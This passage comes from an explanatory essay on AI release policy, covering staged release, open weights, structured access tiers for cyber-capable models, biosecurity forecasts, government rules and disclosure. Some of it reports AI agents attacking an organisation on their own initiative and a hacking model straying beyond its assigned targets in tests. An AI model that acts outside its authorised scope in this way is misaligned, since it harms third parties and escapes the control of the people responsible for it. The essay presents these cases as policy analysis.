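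Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology, but it was not a substantial advance over the best of them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

This is a better test than asking the original model a dangerous question and recording its refusal. But the developer was judging its own product, partly against competitors' models, so the result is open to the same doubts as other estimates of marginal risk. Falling short of o3 is also limited reassurance, because o3 could already match leading virologists on a written test.

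Developers can also try to make the released weights less dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested the effect of removing hazardous biological material from a model's training data. The researchers trained fairly small models from scratch, with and without this filtering. Filtering left the models with much less knowledge of biological threats and about the same performance on unrelated subjects. It also held up far better than safeguards added after training when people later tried to teach the models the missing material.

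The filtered models could still use hazardous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering is therefore most effective against people who cannot find or recognise the right documents. It would probably be less effective against hacking if that skill comes from general ability in coding and reasoning, which no developer wants to remove.

### What forecasters expected

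Experiments that test people's abilities cannot show how many epidemics would follow. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The table gives the experts' median answers.

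| Condition | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but safeguards are in place | 0.4% |

The last row combines three safeguards: leading models must have closed weights, they must have protections against people who try to bypass their refusals, and companies that sell synthetic DNA must screen customers and orders. Together, these safeguards remove about nine tenths of the extra risk in the forecasts, but the forecasts don't separate the effect of closed weights from that of the other two.

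The estimates also seem inconsistent. An AI that lets half of all non-experts make a virus should be much more dangerous than one that passes a written test, yet the experts gave it a slightly lower risk. And the rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent may not all come from AI's ability to pass the test, because if AI passes it early, it has probably improved quickly in other ways too.

Most respondents expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute then tested o3 with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and found that it had already done so by April 2025. But experts overestimated how much AI would help participants in the laboratory trial. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that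 12 percent of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 percent with it. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. Virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30 and 40 percent, and superforecasters were the most accurate, with 8 and 16 percent.

Forecasters had underestimated how well models would do on a written test and overestimated how much the models would help novices in a laboratory. They had also said that the risk of an epidemic would rise fivefold if a model matched virologists on the test. Yet respondents to the second survey, conducted after o3 had done so, still gave a median risk of 0.3 percent for 2028. The two surveys had different respondents, and the second also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Some respondents may have decided that the test mattered less once a model had passed it.

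Their estimates also varied widely. A quarter of the second group put the risk at 0.005 percent or lower, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or higher. When 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimates, nine raised them and 30 made no change. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how different results in a future trial would change their estimates of the risk. The median estimate was 1.3 percent if half of the novices with AI completed the core tasks, and 0.3 percent if one in 20 did. A tenfold increase in laboratory success would raise the estimated risk only about fourfold, presumably because attackers face other obstacles. The forecasters expected 7 percent of novices with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026. That figure may be too low, given the evidence that 2026 models give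 better advice.

### From one participant to a population

An improvement too small for a trial to detect can still matter if enough people receive it. Suppose AI makes novices about 1.4 times as likely to complete the laboratory steps, as Active Site's trial estimated, and so raises the share who succeed from 6.6 to 9.4 percent. A trial would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, roughly 20 times as many as Active Site had.

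The improvement's effect across a population depends on how many people have both the intent and the means. In a hypothetical example, 100 million people can use the model, one in 100,000 of them wants to cause an epidemic, and one in 50 of those can get a laboratory, materials and enough time. That leaves 20 people. The expected number who complete the laboratory steps rises from 1.3 without AI to 1.9 with it. If only one million people can use the model, the expected numbers are 0.013 and 0.019. If nobody with the intent has the means, both are zero, however many people download the model.

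Like the model of many identical holders, this calculation assumes that everyone in the group has the same chance of success. Real attackers would differ from the students in the trial. They might be less capable, or they might keep trying for years and pay for expert help.

AI could also increase the number of would-be attackers who have the means, by helping them find suppliers and equip a laboratory. If one in 25 had the means instead of one in 50, the expected number completing the steps would rise from 1.9 to 3.8. That is a bigger increase than the one from better laboratory skills. The trial could not have detected it because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials.

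## Release policies in practice, from open weights to restricted access

Anyone who releases an AI capability decides who receives it, in what form and when, and whether to keep the ability to withdraw it. The table compares five policies that developers and researchers have used since 2019.

| Policy | Who receives it | Form | Timing | Can the releaser withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release (GPT-2) | Everyone, eventually | Weights, smallest model first | Over nine months | No, but it can cancel later stages |
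| Open weights (Kimi K3) | Everyone | Weights | All at once | No |
| Public service (GPT-6 Astra) | Any customer | Use only, with risky requests blocked | After vetted organisations | Yes |
| Restricted service (Claude Mythos Preview) | Approved organisations | Use only, with fewer blocks | Before any wider release | Yes |
| Tiered data (AI-designed proteins) | Approved researchers | Files | On application | Not once somebody has a copy |

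### GPT-2 and responsible disclosure

In February 2019 OpenAI released only the smallest of four versions of GPT-2. It released larger ones in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe note that OpenAI called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure". The term comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and the public later, so the maker has time to write a patch.

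Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two Brown University students who copied GPT-2, objected to OpenAI's delay in releasing it, saying that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team later published a model in full, he said that they were dangerous and that researchers therefore needed access to them.

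The University of Washington team behind Grover, the fake-news generator, also released it in stages. It published the code and data with the paper, gave the larger weights to researchers who asked by email, and made those weights public several months later. The team argued that malicious actors could easily build their own model and that defenders needed to know what an attack would look like.

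As with software flaws, delaying a release is useful only if somebody can prepare a defence in the meantime and attackers don't already have the knowledge. But a software maker can patch a flaw, whereas fake text threatens every newspaper, shop and reader, and OpenAI had nobody to notify who could fix the problem. One month was therefore no better a standard than nine, because the right delay depends on how long the defence takes to build, and nobody was close to a complete one.

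Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire on when openness helps security. Publishing a program's code tends to help defend it, because flaws are hard to hide and outside programmers can fix them. An army does not publish a map of its minefields, because outsiders have little to teach it. GPT-2 fell between these cases, because outsiders could study its text and build detectors but could not fix people's tendency to believe what they read.

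OpenAI also used the stages as a test, watching for misuse of each version before releasing the next. This can catch an obvious problem, but a lack of misuse of the smallest model is weak evidence about how people would use the largest. The evidence was weaker still because people ran the models on their own computers, where OpenAI could fail to see misuse. A staged release also lasts only as long as everyone else who could release the same thing waits too, and the students published their copy in August, three months before OpenAI's final stage.

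### What a provider can control

Shevlane proposed structured access partly because releasing a model's weights is irreversible. A provider that keeps the weights can change the terms of access when it learns something new.

Separating good uses from bad ones is difficult because a defender and an attacker may send the same request. In a hypothetical example, a service receives a million requests from defenders and 1,000 from attackers. A filter that blocks 95 percent of the attackers' requests and 5 percent of the defenders' would block 950 requests from attackers and 50,000 from defenders, so fewer than 2 percent of the blocked requests would come from attackers.

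The provider can block fewer defensive requests by checking who sends them. Suppose it verifies the defenders who sent 40,000 of those blocked requests and turns the filter off for them. If attackers who send 1 percent of the malicious requests also pass the check, about 60 attacks get through instead of 50. Whether allowing 40,000 more defensive requests justifies ten more attacks depends on how much harm each attack can do, so providers check users more carefully as they remove more blocks.

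Anthropic's programme for security professionals loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified users, with different settings for each tier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 tried ten simulated attacks, five times each. With the public safeguards, the service blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. With the settings for the lowest tier, "Defense Access", it blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. The middle tier, "Red Team Access", is for authorised attacks on one's own or a client's systems. With its settings, the service blocked none of the attempts and the model completed 34.

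The test showed that the tiers separate people by how much of an attack they can carry out. But it included only attacks, which Defense Access is supposed to hinder, so it did not measure how often that tier blocks the ordinary defensive work it is meant to allow.

Structured access has drawbacks that grow as it becomes more successful. Some safety researchers need a model's weights, for example to study its internal workings or test how easily someone could retrain it. Shevlane suggested that providers could build special interfaces for researchers, but the provider would still decide which researchers to admit and what they could examine, and it might refuse someone likely to embarrass it.

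The provider also gains power over everybody who depends on the model. It can see their requests, raise prices or close accounts. A government can also pressure one company far more easily than a million people with copies. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. The administration had also blocked foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced systems. When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be a better home for large security projects of this kind.

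### The dispute over open weights

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made an early and detailed case for caution. They accepted that open release had done much more good than harm for most software and AI so far. But they worried about future models that could cause serious physical harm or disrupt essential services, for instance by helping people make biological weapons or attack infrastructure. They thought developers probably should not release some of these models openly, "at least not initially".

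Seger and colleagues gave several reasons why releasing a model openly might not lead to its flaws being fixed in the way that thousands of volunteers find and fix flaws in open-source software. Finding out why a model behaves dangerously takes more time and money than finding a mistake in ordinary code, and the fix is rarely simple. Even when someone produces a better version, people who want the dangerous behaviour have reason to keep the old one.

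They also argued that developers could provide most of what people value in openness by other means. Developers could give outside experts special access to test a model, share profits, let the public take part in decisions, and release a model in stages. Some models might become safe to open once society had better defences.

These substitutes provide some benefits of open release better than others. Special access can give a chosen team of auditors most of what they need, but it does not let people outside that team discover something the auditors never thought to look for. It also does little to reduce the concentration of power, since the company that grants access can take it away.

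Privacy is an even clearer case. Anthropic generally requires members of its security programme to let it retain their data so it can check for misuse. Help Net Security describes a temporary exception for some customers and a planned system in which companies would store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sharing its records with anyone. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) lists control of data among the main reasons organisations choose open models, along with cost, the freedom to modify them and independence from foreign suppliers. Canada's national AI strategy supports open models for similar reasons.

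Switching to open-weight models can save companies a lot of money. The European bank Revolut reported cutting its coding costs by 90 percent after it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. Competition from these models also limits what closed providers can charge the customers who stay with them.

Supporters of openness also argue that it improves security. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation told Cybernews that everyone can see an open model's weaknesses, so people can also fix them. That holds for a company repairing its own copy but, as Seger and colleagues pointed out, much less for copies other people hold. Hugging Face's use of an open model to defend itself in July 2026 is better evidence for the security argument. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues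 that restricting open models would be more dangerous than the models themselves because it would reduce innovation and liberty. It doesn't estimate either danger, so a reader who fears a pandemic more than slow innovation has little reason to agree.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different models in mind. Seger and colleagues wrote that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the level of danger they feared, while most defenders of openness are thinking of current models. Both sides could be right about the same model at the time of its release. They would still disagree about the burden of proof, because the more cautious side wants evidence of safety before an irreversible release, and defenders of openness want evidence of harm before a restriction.

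### Governments and developers

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting the open-weight models then available. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. A year later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan went further and encouraged open models, partly so that American ones would become a worldwide standard.

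In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary programme under which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. On 4 August officials told the leading American developers that the programme would not cover open-weight models from their Chinese rivals, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wanted to support American open models and that formal regulation would be out of date within days.

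The exemption is odd in terms of risk, because the programme reviews closed models, which their makers can still correct after release, but leaves out open-weight models, which nobody can recall. It makes more sense on practical grounds. A voluntary programme could not compel a company in Beijing to take part, and CAISI can test a model itself once the weights are public, although by then a bad result can only warn defenders.

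Officials have also considered bans. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a July New York Times report that the White House preferred to ban particular Chinese models on national security grounds. Such a ban could stop American companies from hosting a model, and law-abiding security teams would comply with it, but criminals with a copy would ignore it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks if governments apply them at the right points. Controls on weights have to come before publication.

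The European Union's AI Act exempts developers who publish a model under a free and open licence from some of the paperwork it requires for other general-purpose models. They lose this exemption if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. Reporting is harder for an open model, because its developer may never learn of an incident on somebody else's computer.

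China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, also warns that flaws in an open model can pass to the products people build on it, and that AI could spread knowledge about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. But the framework is not legally binding, and Chinese companies have continued to publish the most capable open models.

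Developers' positions tend to follow their commercial interests. Microsoft and Google, which signed the July letter against restrictions, sell access to open models through their cloud services. Nvidia, whose chief executive says that open models improve security, sells processors to whoever runs them. Anthropic loses customers to cheaper open models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. The Decoder also cites a report that Anthropic and OpenAI have privately lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open models, although OpenAI signed the letter. A company's stated level of concern is therefore weak evidence about the risk, though its position may still be right.

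Some Americans want more open models for the sake of safety. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that people will use open models regardless, and that the United States should make developing safer ones a national priority rather than leave that work to China. Safer models would help with users who accept the default version, but less with attackers, who can choose the least safe model available.

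American companies also have commercial reasons to release open-weight models. Amazon has introduced its first, and Nvidia plans to expand its own range, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. In the latest week tracked as of 3 December 2026, Chinese laboratories' models accounted for 73 percent of the text processed through OpenRouter and American laboratories' for 19 percent. If these companies succeed, an agreement to hold back a dangerous open model will have to include more companies.

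### Who received Mythos Preview

The comparison with software flaws fitted GPT-2 badly, but it fits Mythos Preview much better because that model finds software flaws. Anthropic could give Mythos Preview to the people who would write the patches, before attackers had anything like it. In May 2026, Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to make such a model safe for general release.

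Anthropic started with about 50 organisations, and offered them and later participants up to $100 million of free use. In June it admitted about 150 more, from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. So it chose them by how many others each could protect, which is a sensible way to allocate a small number of places.

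But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. By that measure, at most about one in a thousand had access. The others had to rely on the partners' patches or on weaker public models.

The partners found many flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of the Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, and had outside firms check most of a sample of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated serious. About 91 percent were real, and 62 percent were both real and as serious as the model had rated them.

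Repairs came more slowly. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14 percent. Anthropic had yet to report another 827. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. The share patched was low partly because many reports were recent and a typical serious flaw took two weeks to patch.

Companies using a public model on their own code did better. They patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this is largely because a company can change its own code at once, while an outsider has to persuade a volunteer to make the change. Defenders who can fix the code themselves may therefore achieve more with a good model than outsiders can with a better one.

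By October the partners had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws, and makers had released more than 9,300 patches. The data came from only 33 organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, and Anthropic believes the true total is at least five times higher. The two figures do not show what share of the flaws has been fixed, because one patch can fix many flaws and a company can repair its own servers without publishing anything. Even so, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough.

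Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) was harsher. It denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it instead of releasing details. The first claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks, although a model can be much better at long attacks and only slightly better at finding flaws. The complaint about details is fair, because outsiders cannot check a count of secret flaws and the company that publishes the count also sells the model.

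### Who received Astra

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. In September, OpenAI gave the model first to vetted organisations in its Daybreak programme, while paying customers waited (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). Daybreak has a tier for general defence, called Blue, and a more restricted one for authorised attacks, called Red.

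On 5 November OpenAI gave selected Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version trained to find flaws. It also extended early access to Astra through Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that an early search with the new model found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated as high severity. Mozilla has since fixed many of them.

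Vetting customers does not protect against a model that attacks someone on its own initiative, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore tested whether GPT-6 Cyber would stay within its assigned targets when easier ones were nearby. Without special instructions, it strayed in 0.07 percent of runs, compared with 5.51 percent for its predecessor. At the lower rate, a million runs would still produce about 700 violations. OpenAI observed no violations when the model was given safety instructions.

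Many defenders met frequent refusals from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* relayed OpenAI's own figures from August, which TechRadar could not verify. On a set of defenders' requests, the ordinary model complied with 1.5 percent, the same model in the Blue tier with 2 percent, and the specialised model in the Red tier with 95 percent. The Blue figure is surprisingly low for a tier meant for most defenders, unless the test consisted mainly of the riskier requests.

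The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some researchers say the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models without safeguards. Anthropic's Red Team tier excludes individual researchers, and its terms exclude Chinese and Russian firms, even though those firms' software also runs on other people's computers.

A restriction of this kind can protect the public while open models are much weaker than the restricted one. As open models catch up, the restriction hinders attackers less and less, while still hindering defenders without approval as much as before. Anthropic's top tier adds a political difficulty, because the company reviews each applicant together with the US government. The government may be good at spotting foreign spies, but it may not be the best judge of which foreign electricity companies deserve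 protection.

### Tiered access to dangerous data

Biologists had no system for giving sensitive details to vetted laboratories when they argued over the H5N1 papers in 2011. A team led by Microsoft researchers set one up for a study published in *Science* in October 2025. The team used AI tools to redesign the proteins of toxins and viruses so that the DNA encoding them looked unlike anything on a DNA supplier's list of dangerous sequences. The software that suppliers use to screen orders missed many of the redesigned versions.

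The team treated this much like a software flaw. Before publishing, it privately told government officials and the makers of the screening software about it, and helped develop patches. The patched software caught most of the sequences likely to work but missed a few. Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so the study could not establish how many would have been dangerous.

Anyone can read the paper, but the sequences and some of the code are available only through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, an independent organisation. It checks applicants' identities and purposes, and sets stricter conditions for the more hazardous files. The arrangement also provides for opening the material later if the danger passes, which would have suited the botulinum toxin sequence.

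A file is harder to control than a service. Once a researcher has downloaded the sequences, the organisation cannot see what happens to them, and an agreement not to share them works only if recipients comply. Suppose each recipient independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking the data. The chance of at least one leak is then 18 percent with 20 recipients and 87 percent with 200. Tiered access can therefore stay safe only if the group stays small or the data become less dangerous with time, as they do when suppliers improve their screening.

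### Using the adaptation period

Restricting access mostly delays the spread of AI capabilities. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in a 2025 essay that trying to prevent that spread permanently is the wrong approach to misuse. She argued that the cost of reaching a given capability falls so quickly that permanent control would need ever more intrusive surveillance of computers and their owners. She proposed instead using the time before a capability becomes widespread, which she called the "adaptation buffer", to prepare for it.

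*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by Bernardi and colleagues, describes what society could do with the time gained by restricting access. People can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage afterwards. For faked voices, a provider might check the identity of anyone who clones a voice, a bank might call customers back before moving their money, and a law might require the bank to refund customers it failed to protect. The calls and refunds still work when a criminal has an open model on his own computer.

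In a hypothetical example, a developer has a six-month lead. Software makers can fix one weakness in four months, but hospitals need eighteen months to replace the machines that have a second weakness.

| Situation | Four-month repair | Eighteen-month repair |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders start at once | Ready 2 months early | 12 months late |
| Defenders start after 3 months | 1 month late | 15 months late |
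| The announcement halves the lead | 1 month late | 15 months late |
| Others also wait, so the lead lasts 20 months | Ready 16 months early | Ready 2 months early |

If defenders start at once, the developer's lead over its rivals gives them enough time to protect the software but not the hospitals. Starting three months late does as much damage as losing the lead three months early. Announcing a danger lets defenders prepare for it, but it may also make rivals work faster. A private warning reduces this risk, but it reaches only the defenders the developer thinks to warn. Because the hospitals' old machines can't be repaired in time, they would have to be disconnected from the internet or protected in some other way, or developers would have to agree to wait much longer.

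The length of the real lead is also uncertain. In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. If open models had kept the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured before Mythos Preview, they would have matched its April abilities between August and November 2026. A hospital that planned for June 2027 could have been exposed for most of a year.

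Toner's approach also assumes that an adequate defence exists. If none does, the buffer only postpones the harm, which strengthens the case for keeping the weights private as long as possible. Seger and colleagues' suggestion that models might become safe to open later depends on the same assumption.

### Capability reports and what they leave out

Outsiders can judge these policies only if developers report what their models can do, but such reports can also help attackers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, with each major new model, a report summarising its catastrophic risks. Developers may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe what kind of information they removed and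 why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

Companies can sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a full report on the risks of each of their most advanced models. They also publish a summary if the public needs the information to assess or reduce those risks, but leave out details that would weaken their protections or reveal commercial secrets.

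A redaction can be reasonable and also convenient for the developer. Suppose a developer's tests show that its safeguards fail against one particular way of wording a request. Publishing the wording would help attackers immediately. Publishing the failure rate, say 30 percent of tests, would help them less and would give customers and legislators information they need. If the developer removes both and marks each "removed for public safety", readers cannot judge whether either removal was justified. Someone outside the company has to read the full version to check, as the AI Office can.

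Even a well-redacted report creates some attention hazard, as a benchmark score does, because it can help criminals choose a model as well as warn defenders. Publication is likely to do more good than harm when the model is behind strong controls and defenders can act on the news. The case for publishing is probably weaker when the weights are already public and no defence exists, although by then many attackers will have run their own tests. Secrecy about the tests is harder to justify. The Straits Times reported in August that the White House might keep its entire testing framework private, which would leave the public unable to judge what passing it meant.

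Software researchers deal with part of this problem by setting a deadline for disclosure. Anthropic follows the convention that whoever finds a flaw publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. Others can check what Anthropic eventually discloses against the hashes it has published. Anthropic at first required its partners to keep their findings confidential, but within about a month it relaxed the terms to let them share their findings, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. California's law sets no such deadline. A developer has to keep the unredacted report for five years, but does not have to publish the redacted parts once the danger has passed.
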